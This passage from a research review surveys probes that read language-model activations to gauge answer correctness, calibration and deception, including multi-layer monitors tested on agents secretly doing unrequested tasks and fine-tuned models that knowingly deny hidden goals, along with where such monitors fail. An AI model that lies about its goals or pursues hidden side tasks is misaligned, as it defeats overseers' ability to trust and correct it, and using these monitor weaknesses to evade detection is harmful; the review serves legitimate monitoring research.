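Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict the correctness of forecasts by Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to forecast news events. They probed all 36 layers at seven points from the start to the end of the model's reasoning, and combined the vectors from different tokens in three ways. The probes separated right forecasts from wrong ones best in layers 19 to 24, at depths of about 0.53 to 0.67.

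Probes that read activations only up to the start of the reasoning already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Every attempt at a question has the same activations at that point, so these probes can only rank questions by difficulty and can't distinguish good attempts at a question from bad ones.

The probes could also be detecting whether the prompt contains the answer, which is a cruder signal than the model's confidence. Forecasts were 86% to 94% accurate when a news passage in the prompt contained the answer, and 26% to 33% accurate otherwise. If one prompt in ten contained the answer, and accuracies were 90% with it and 30% without it, a probe that detected only the answer's presence would have an AUROC of about 0.62. The actual figure is well above this, so the probes probably detect something finer.

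Calibration depended more on how the probe combined tokens than on which layer it read. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, separated right answers from wrong ones well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which measure how features vary together across the text, separated them about as well and were much better calibrated.

The covariance probe at layer 21 had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities, but their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.756 and 0.758. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 75% were right 44% of the time, so the stated probabilities were too high but in the right order. If the late layers had merged different degrees of confidence, the stated probabilities should have ranked forecasts worse than the probe did.

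In GLM-4.5-Air, another open model, stated confidence did rank forecasts worse than a probe at layer 18, with an AUROC of 0.691 compared with 0.783. The probe's advantage remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference that remained after a similar check could have been due to chance.

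### Before and after the answer

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also used probes to predict whether answers from five open, instruction-tuned models were correct. One set of probes read the model before it answered, at the end of a prompt asking how likely it was to succeed, and another read it afterwards, at the end of a prompt asking how likely its answer was to be right. The questions covered facts, logic and maths.

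Kale sampled only every eighth layer and concluded that calibration is usually best around layers 16 to 24 and often gets worse toward the final layers. The table below shows Kale's results, averaged over the three subjects, for the four models that have a layer 32.

| Layer | ECE before answering | ECE after answering | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
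| 16 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 24 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Between layers 16 and 32, ECE after answering rises by about 40%, while AUROC falls by only 0.03 or 0.04. Merging would lower AUROC without raising ECE, as in the worked example, where ECE stays at zero. Overfitting is a likelier cause of the rising ECE. Each probe had 128 inputs and about a thousand training examples, and a probe that fits chance patterns gives probabilities that are too extreme, especially where the real signal is weak.

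The small drop in AUROC could be due to compression, but Kale's method cannot show whether the information is faint or absent. Before training each probe, Kale kept only the 128 directions along which the activations varied most. A compressed distinction lies along a direction with little variation, so this step could discard it.

The results also provide little evidence about the end of the network in most of these models. Layer 32 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B but only halfway through Qwen3-32B. Llama shows a clear decline on factual questions after answering, with AUROC falling from 0.79 at layer 16 to 0.66 at layer 32 and ECE doubling from 0.09 to 0.18. In Qwen3-32B, calibration after answering was best for all three subjects at layer 16, only a quarter of the way through the network, so no single relative depth fits both models.

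In Kale's main proposal, a predictor reads the model before it answers and learns to imitate the probe that reads the model afterwards, so there is no need to wait for the answer. On factual questions, this method raised AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731, about two-thirds of the way to the later probe's 0.756 by Kale's calculation. The gains did not carry over reliably from one subject to another.

### Right and wrong answers that both sound confident

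Li and colleagues came closer to testing compression, because they compared answers within one category. Their probes had to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model had said "yes" to both. They trained a probe at every layer for each of the six tokens between the answer and the "yes" or "no".

In both Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, the probes were near chance in the early layers. AUROC rose toward the middle of the network and then levelled off. If the model compressed its confident answers into one category, AUROC should have fallen in late layers, as right and wrong answers moved closer together. But the AUROCs by layer come from the probes' own training examples, which inflates them. The labels also only distinguish right from wrong, so a probe could score well by spotting obvious errors and still be unable to tell 80% confidence from 95%.

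To correct the model's overconfidence, Li and colleagues used the probe at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, about halfway through the network. When the probe flagged a confident answer as probably wrong, they rescaled the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers at the last token before the "yes" or "no". This changed 82.2% of the unwarranted yeses to no, along with 10.8% of the warranted ones. On problems not used for training, the AUROC of the model's own yes-or-no score rose from 0.665 to 0.903.

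The middle layers therefore contained evidence of errors, but this evidence had little effect on the model's normal output. The method worked less well in Gemma3-4B, where it corrected 52.5% of unwarranted yeses and the probes separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

A probe for stated confidence predicts how confident the model will say it is, which may have little to do with whether its answer is right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as a graded measure of accuracy. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict this share from activations at the end of the prompt. Other probes predicted the number the model gave when asked only how confident it was.

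At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy. On new questions, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, while the best probe for stated confidence explained 85% of the variation in the stated numbers. High and low stated confidence became clearly separable in later layers.

The two probes read nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. This alone proves little, because two random directions among thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions that predict each quantity, and the two sets were almost as far apart as random sets would be.

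The relationship also depends on the prompt. When the model was asked only about its confidence, the direction separating high from low confidence and the direction separating high from low accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it was asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell to −0.63. A probe trained on stated confidence could therefore mislead if users phrase their requests differently from the training prompts.

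These results suggest that a monitor meant to catch errors should be trained on correctness. The correlation of 0.80 shows that a middle-to-late layer contains at least some graded information. But a probe that only separated easy questions from hard ones could also produce a high correlation, so this result doesn't show that the layer distinguishes degrees of confidence within the confident range.

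### The model's own probability, layer by layer

Measuring the probability that a model assigns to its answer doesn't require a trained probe. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the model's output step to each intermediate layer, much as Weng and colleagues did to measure refusal. It then compared each layer's probability for the model's final choice with how often that choice was correct, using multiple-choice questions in many languages.

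In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from layer 24 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At the last layer, this model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mostly on English makes the last layer specialise in English output and work less well for other languages.

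Some of the advantage of intermediate layers may be an artefact of ECE. When the output step is applied to successive layers, the probability of the final answer tends to start low and rise. If that probability ends above the model's accuracy, it has to pass the accuracy level on the way up. ECE can be low at the layer where the two match, even if every answer gets the same score.

When confidence was measured by the gap between the two most likely tokens on maths problems that the model solves in writing, ECE was lowest at layer 23 in Bengali, where the model solved 18% of the problems. It was lowest at layer 27 in French and Thai, where the model solved 41%, and between layers 28 and 30 in languages where it solved 45% to 64%. The Bengali result is the most dramatic in the study, with ECE falling from 66.0% to 1.6%, but it may mean little more than that the scores at that layer happened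 to average about 18%, the share of problems the model solved.

AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities rank answers, is a better guide, but the evidence is mixed. On multiple-choice questions, reading the best single layer instead of the last raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71 in the Llama model but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.67 in Aya, a multilingual model.

This could be due to the wording of the answer rather than lost confidence. In Chinese, Llama's average probability for its chosen option was 23.2%. If four options shared all the probability, the most likely one would have at least 25%, so the last layer evidently put some on other tokens. But the answer format cannot explain everything, because Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with two other ways of scoring the options.

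Poor calibration at an early layer may only show that nobody trained the output step to use that layer. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) tested models that reuse their layers and can stop early. It fitted a temperature, the number that the model's logits must be divided by for its probabilities to match the observed frequencies. A temperature of 1 means no correction is needed. In models trained at a fixed depth, the temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shallower depth and dropped to about 1 only at full depth. In models trained at varying depths, it was near 1 throughout.

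### Overconfidence from post-training

Post-training is another possible explanation for poor confidence readings near the output. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained versions produced 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers to which they gave a probability of at least 95%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of these answers rose from 38 to 596, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262.

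The tuned models also got fewer answers right. Llama's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, which could have raised ECE by about 0.10 if confidence had stayed the same. The rest of the increase must come from higher confidence.

The chat format explains only part of the effect. When Huang and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same plain prompts, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found instruction-tuned models less well calibrated than base models, with or without a chat template. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), however, found that instruction tuning raised confidence without shifting calibration uniformly.

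Post-training can also make it harder to rank right answers above wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues did this by checking whether repeated samples agreed in meaning, the AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tuned models' probabilities often bunch up near 1, while base models' probabilities vary more. This looks much like the merged groups in the worked example, but it happens in the output rather than in a hidden layer.

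To find where the overconfidence arises, Huang and colleagues applied the output step to every layer of Mistral-7B. For answers that ended up with a probability of at least 95%, they measured the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens. The gap stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then rose above 4 within three layers. Base and tuned models showed the same pattern.

So post-training makes the late jump happen for many more wrong answers, but does not seem to create it. As with the refusal-writing score, small values in the middle layers don't mean those layers lack information about confidence, because correctness probes work well there even in tuned models.

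Some evidence suggests that late layers can carry graded confidence when training rewards it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state calibrated confidence, and concluded that the signal already existed in the pretrained model and that training mainly improved how late layers turn it into words. After training, the model stated low confidence on most of its errors. If later layers inevitably compressed confidence, this training should have had much less signal to use.

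### A test that could separate the explanations

The existing evidence best fits the explanation that late layers specialise in predicting the next word. This would explain why stated confidence becomes easy to read in late layers while information about correctness often doesn't improve, and why the last layer is best calibrated in English but not in other languages. Post-training clearly adds overconfidence at the output, but probes can still find errors inside the tuned model. The evidence for compression is weak because the studies that measured ranking found either no loss in late layers or a loss that other causes could explain.

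None of these studies was designed to compare the three explanations. A direct test could copy the speech experiments and use two pairs of question groups, with the same gap in log odds within each pair. One pair would cross the boundary between probably wrong and probably right, such as questions the model answers correctly 22% and 78% of the time. Both groups in the other pair would be on the probably right side, at 60% and 95%. At every layer, separate probes reading the same token would be tested on how well they distinguish the two groups in each pair.

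| Explanation | 22% against 78% | 60% against 95% | Base and tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Stays readable to the end | Fades with depth | Same pattern in both |
| Next-word specialisation | Fades late if the next word doesn't depend on it | Fades along with the first pair | Same pattern in both |
| Overconfidence from post-training | May fade near the output | Fades near the output | Fades only in the tuned model |

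The experiment would need to run the base and tuned versions of one model on identical text. It would also need two prompts, one where the next word is a confidence rating and one where it isn't. If the late layers specialise in predicting the next word, they should keep more information about confidence with the first prompt.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Miao and Ungar came closest, using graded accuracy and probing every layer in base and tuned versions of three models. But they did not report separate scores for the confident range, and they tested whether base-model directions still work after tuning for stated confidence, not for accuracy. Huang and colleagues had checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, which could show when any loss appears.

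Fifty answers per question would be enough to tell 60% from 95%, since the standard errors are about 7 and 3 percentage points. Telling 95% from 99% would take several hundred answers per question, because with fifty the sampling noise is nearly as large as the difference.

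## Monitors that read several layers at once

The best layer to read depends on the target. Correctness is often easiest to read near the middle of a network, and stated confidence in later layers. But a model computes all its layers for every token, so a monitor can read several of them and learn during training how much weight to give each one.

### Averaging, joining and attending

The simplest way to use several layers is to train a separate probe at each one and average the scores. This helps to the extent that the probes make different mistakes. If each probe's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two probes have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ probes has an error variance of

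$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If six probes each have an AUROC of 0.86, averaging their scores raises it to 0.92 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, but only to 0.87 when it is 0.9. Probes on neighbouring layers probably make very similar errors, so six widely spaced layers should help more than six adjacent ones.

An average also gives a layer that is wrong the same weight as the others. If a new kind of lie looks honest at one layer and deceptive at another, as in Al Zami and colleagues' results, the two scores partly cancel, and the monitor does worse than it would by reading the better layer alone.

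Another design joins the layers' vectors into one long input and fits all the weights together:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell w_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x) + b$$

A probe that reads six layers of 4,096 numbers each has 24,576 weights, as many as six separate probes combined. But fitting them jointly lets the probe use combinations of layers that separate probes would miss. If the weights are $w$ for layer 40, $-w$ for layer 20 and zero for the other four, the score equals $w \cdot (h_{40} - h_{20})$, which is what the layers in between added to the residual stream along $w$. The probe could then detect a change between the two layers even if neither vector is informative by itself.

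In both designs the weights are the same for every text. Attention lets them depend on the text, so a probe can give most weight to the few tokens and layers that matter in a particular conversation. The activations form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. With 1,000 tokens and six layers, attention between all pairs of cells takes 36 million comparisons. An axial probe attends across tokens within each layer and then across layers at each token, which takes about 6 million.

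### Reading how a score changes with depth

A monitor could also look at the path a score takes through the network. Mohammad and Bayazıt do this for harmful requests in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. At each layer they compute a harm direction from labelled prompts,

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

where the two $\mu$ terms are the average activations for harmful and safe prompts, and $S_\ell$ measures how much prompts with the same label vary. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which such prompts differ anyway, for example because of their length. The score $p_\ell$ is the cosine similarity between $v_\ell$ and the activations at the prompt's last token.

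In Llama-3.1-8B, scores for harmful prompts stayed near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily and ended above roughly 0.4, while scores for safe prompts stayed flat or wavered. Mohammad and Bayazıt reduce each prompt's path of scores across the layers to seven numbers: the final score, the mean, the total rise, the average curvature, the share of layers at which the score went up, the first layer where it passed a threshold, and the score at that layer. A network with 288 weights uses these numbers to classify the prompt. It can distinguish a prompt whose score reaches 0.4 by rising at 25 of 31 steps from one whose score reaches 0.4 by jumping at the very end.

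The table gives its average F1 over eight sets of prompts. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the classifier uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Eight best layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
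| All layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Using every layer beat the best single layer by about one point, and eight layers gave at least half of that gain. Mohammad and Bayazıt picked the best single layer after seeing the scores, which inflates its score, so the true advantage of using every layer may be slightly larger. The advantage was clearest on disguised harmful requests, where using the full path instead of the final score alone raised OLMo2's F1 from 96.3 to 98.4. However, a classifier that used random directions still reached 77 to 80 (last row of the table), so much of the score doesn't depend on having found a direction for harm.

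Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the gain to disguised requests revealing their intent gradually. This seems to confuse order in the text with order in the layers. The path follows the last token's activations through the layers, after the model has processed the whole prompt, so a request that unfolds slowly in the text need not produce a slow rise across layers. The rise might also partly reflect the model forming a refusal, since activations at the end of a prompt carry the decision whether to refuse as well as the recognition of harm.

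The method also does not replace separate safety classifiers. The best of the four classifiers in the comparison averaged 87.8. Only the OLMo2 version of the method beat that average, and it trailed the classifier by 4.3 and 8.4 points on two of the eight sets.

### The FIBS training set and its definition of belief

The largest test of multi-layer probes for deception is *Telling FIBS*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in October 2026. FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings") is a collection of 163,016 transcripts labelled for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. These count whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone, while misleading but true statements are excluded.

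The researchers say that a model believes a statement if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output.
- The model asserts it when nothing pushes the other way, but denies it under some pressure or incentive.
- The model did well in training on data that it could only predict by taking the statement to be true.

If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model then tells the user that it passed, the reply counts as a knowing falsehood under the first condition. Anyone with the transcript can check this, and the label stays the same whichever model reads the text. All the training data is of this kind, except for some cases that rest on well-known facts. The harder tests come from the other two conditions, where the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model is lying.

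The first condition assumes that the model took in the evidence. An agent that overlooks one line in a long log makes an honest mistake, but the definition would count its statement as a lie. The second condition defines belief by behaviour, as most of this literature does. To apply it, the researchers asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They then gave a hint that pushed the model toward a different answer.

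About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply can be true or false regardless of whether the first answer was true. Lying is therefore not tied to any one wording, because "Yes" is a lie in some transcripts and honest in others. The collection has equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts, and an estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Few transcripts include written reasoning, and most of the models tested did not write any of the text.

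### Four probes on the same six layers

The researchers trained four kinds of probe, all reading layers at relative depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. Two of them average scores from separate layers. One uses a linear probe at each layer and the other a small neural network, and both read a single token near the end of the transcript. The researchers combine the layers as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell}\left(p_\ell^{\text{deny}} - p_\ell^{\text{admit}}\right)$$

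where $k$ is the number of layers used, and the two $p_\ell$ terms are the probabilities of a falsehood that the probe at layer $\ell$ gives to two versions of the transcript. Both versions end with a follow-up question, but in one the filled-in answer denies any falsehood and in the other it admits one. Suppose the question is "Did you respond truthfully?" If the model's reply was false, "Yes" is a lie and "No" is an admission. A good probe might give the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.2, a difference of 0.7. If the reply was true, "Yes" is honest and "No" is false, so the difference is negative. Features that both versions share, such as topic and tone, largely cancel.

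The average includes only layers whose probes had a training loss below 0.6. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so the rule excludes only layers where the probe learned almost nothing, and all six layers passed. The rule would still include a layer whose probe does well in training but whose predictions reverse on a new kind of lie.

The third probe rescales each layer's vector to a standard size, so that the longer vectors of late layers don't dominate, and concatenates the six. It then compresses each token's combined vector to 64 numbers and classifies the transcript from their averages and covariances across tokens. The covariances show which of these numbers tend to rise and fall together. The fourth is an axial probe with four rounds of attention. Both probes read every token of the last user message and the model's reply.

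### Results on agents and hidden goals

SHADE-Arena and BashArena are benchmarks in which AI agents use tools and, in some runs, also do something the user didn't ask for. The probes had to identify the steps from the point where the agent began the unrequested activity onward. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor given only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

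These small gaps grow when false alarms have to be rare. On BashArena, at thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the joined probe caught 73% of unwanted steps and the text monitor caught 35%. The researchers set both thresholds on the test data, so a deployed system might do worse.

The text monitors also had less information. They saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, which contained the extra instructions, whereas the agent's activations presumably reflect that prompt. In the largest Qwen model's SHADE-Arena runs, however, a probe that recognised only the instructions would have an AUROC of about 0.83, because 35% of the innocent steps came from runs with the extra instructions, before the agent had acted on them.

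In another test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, a reader could not tell from the text which one. The axial probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

Results varied more across the full set of eight models with hidden goals, where the axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to nearly 1. The lowest score was for a model trained to answer maths questions wrongly in English and to deny doing so. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of this behaviour. The researchers suggest that without the example the model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial wasn't knowingly false. That is plausible, but the example could instead have made an existing belief easier for the probe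 to read.

### How much the extra layers contribute

All four probes read the same six layers, so we can learn little about the value of extra layers by comparing them. The table gives the share of unwanted SHADE-Arena steps that each probe caught in two large open models, at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps.

| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters (Kimi K3) | Caught, Kimi K3 | Caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
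|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | One | 43,014 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small network, averaged | One | 11.0 million | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Joined | Last two messages | 5.5 million | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | Last two messages | 8.1 million | 61.2% | 29.9% |

In Kimi K3, the probes that read many tokens did far better. The number of parameters can't fully explain this, since the averaged network has the most and caught half as many steps as the axial probe. The joined and axial probes read more tokens than the averaged ones and also combine layers before producing a score, so either difference could explain their lead. In Nemotron-3 Ultra, the order reversed and the simplest probe did best.

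An appendix to *Telling FIBS* does report results for single layers. On seven of the models with hidden goals, the researchers tested linear probes at each of the four deeper layers, from depth 0.55 to 0.9, without a follow-up question. The table gives AUROC, and for the linear probes it shows the highest and lowest results among those four layers. The last row is the single-layer probe from Cooney and colleagues' earlier study, which used different training data and a follow-up question.

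| Probe | Four assorted goals | Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | Wrong maths answers | Median of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axial, six layers | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Linear, best single layer | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Linear, worst single layer | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Cooney and colleagues, one layer | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Among the linear probes, a bad choice of layer could lower the median by 0.12. The axial probe had a higher median than the best linear probe, but it did not do better on the wrong maths answers. This is the closest FIBS comes to measuring how much reading more layers helps, but the axial probe again read more tokens and had vastly more parameters. A linear probe on all six layers at the same token would have been a fairer comparison.

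Asking the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" removed most of the differences between the four probes, which then had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91 over all eight models. Comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as its next word also gave 0.91. This fits the idea that late layers specialise in predicting the next word. When that word depends on whether the model was honest, the output contains information about its honesty. A good question may therefore help as much as a more elaborate probe.

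*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests the effect of the number of layers more cleanly. In it, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained a linear probe on the joined activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract harmful information, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, and every version with fewer layers did worse. Here the type of probe stayed the same, so the extra layers explain the gain more convincingly. However, each added layer also gives the probe more weights, and the result covers only one model and one kind of misuse.

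### What Google and Anthropic chose

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead read a single layer of Gemini, halfway through the model. They list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. Most of their work went into how a probe should combine information from different tokens.

Their results show how much the method of combining tokens can matter when the layer stays fixed. An attention probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 88% of harmful requests in very long prompts, because the surrounding text diluted the signal. A similar probe that averaged within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average missed 3%. Both were trained only on short prompts. Such a large gain without changing the layer is a good reason not to attribute the axial probe's lead to the layers it reads.

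Anthropic's system combines the layers and adds a second stage of screening. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, for about 1% extra computation. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges and that the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

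Combining a probe with a text classifier works well because they make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two fail more independently than a pair of text classifiers does. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, only 1% escape both when the misses are independent, compared with 10% when both miss the same exchanges. Adding a text classifier may therefore help more than reading another layer, which would probably lead to errors similar to those from the layers already in use.

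The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds that the probes' performance also depended on smoothing their scores and on a weighted training loss. So even in the system with the strongest case for reading all layers, the choice of layers was only one of several that mattered.

A monitor can also reuse a model's layers without probing them. In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers made by retraining only a model's last few layers to detect harmful content and sharing the rest with the original model. The best version added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% more computation. Late layers normally prepare the next word, which is a problem for monitors, but retraining avoids this by giving those layers a new task.

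### Translating activations into text

One recent tool, the activation oracle, is a copy of a language model trained further to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. To test one on the models with hidden goals, the FAR.AI researchers ran each model on a conversation and recorded the residual stream at every token in all 64 layers. They then gave the oracle a prompt with one placeholder for each recorded token, followed by the question "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" At every layer, they replaced the oracle's activations at the placeholders with the recorded ones. They did not give the oracle the text of the conversation. Its score was the probability it gave to "No".

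In *Telling FIBS*, the oracle's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to nearly 1, with a median of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. The oracle did better on three of the eight models, worse on one and about the same on four. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, it caught a median of 43% of the lies, compared with 40% for the probe. This is a small advantage for a far larger network that had access to every layer and every token, and that takes much more compute to run.

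An oracle can answer new questions without new training, which makes it more useful for investigating a suspicious case than for screening all traffic. But its fluent answers may be wrong, and a reader can't tell from the text whether they are.

### The costs of reading more layers

The most obvious drawback of reading several layers is the storage it requires. In the largest Qwen model that FAR.AI tested, each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 82 megabytes for one layer, 490 megabytes for six and 4.9 gigabytes for all 60. Kramár and colleagues save their single layer's activations to disk, which lets them try many probes quickly. They note that Anthropic's team, which uses activations from many layers, recommends rerunning the model during training instead. Even with one layer, training on very long prompts cost Google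 22 times as much as training on short ones.

A finished probe can take up little storage. Mohammad and Bayazıt's method keeps one direction per layer, or 262 kilobytes for a model with 32 layers. The computation for each prompt is also negligible compared with running the model.

Delay depends on the design. A probe at a middle layer has its score before the model finishes processing the token, while a probe that uses the last layer has to wait, though only for a fraction of one step. Reading many tokens can be a bigger burden, since a naive attention probe would go back over the whole conversation at every new token. Kramár and colleagues show that a simple one can avoid this. Its output after $n$ tokens is

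$$A_n = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

where $v_j$ is the value at token $j$ and $s_j$ sets its weight. The monitor only has to keep the two sums and add a term to each when a token arrives. This doesn't work for probes with several rounds of attention, such as FAR.AI's axial probe, which have to keep information about earlier tokens. Follow-up questions add a delay of their own, because the model has to process the question and both possible answers after every step.

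Overfitting is probably the most serious drawback. The axial probe is more flexible than the linear probes and fit the training distribution better. On Nemotron-3 Ultra's activations from held-out FIBS transcripts, it had an AUROC of 0.999, while the linear probes averaged 0.969. On SHADE-Arena, however, it caught 30% of that model's unwanted steps, while the averaged linear probe caught 46%.

Thresholds can fail to transfer too. For the test with misleading hints, the researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of honest FIBS answers. In the larger models, the axial probe flagged between 0% and 7% of the test's honest answers, close to the target. In the two smallest models, the joined and axial probes flagged between 20% and 97%. More training data helps, with no clear sign that gains had levelled off at about 153,000 transcripts, but few developers have that many labelled lies. With a few hundred,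 a linear probe on a handful of layers is a safer choice than a small transformer.

Every new model needs new probes, whether they read one layer or several, because its activations have different meanings. Reading more layers means extracting and processing more activations each time, but the developer doesn't have to search for the best layer. FAR.AI used the same six relative depths in nine models from three families, and the training settings it had chosen on one large model were the best or second-best in seven of eight checks on two others. The labels can also be reused, because they depend on the text rather than on the model. For the hidden-goal tests, though, the researchers trained separate probes for each of the eight fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so a developer who updates a model often should plan to retrain and retest its monitor each time.
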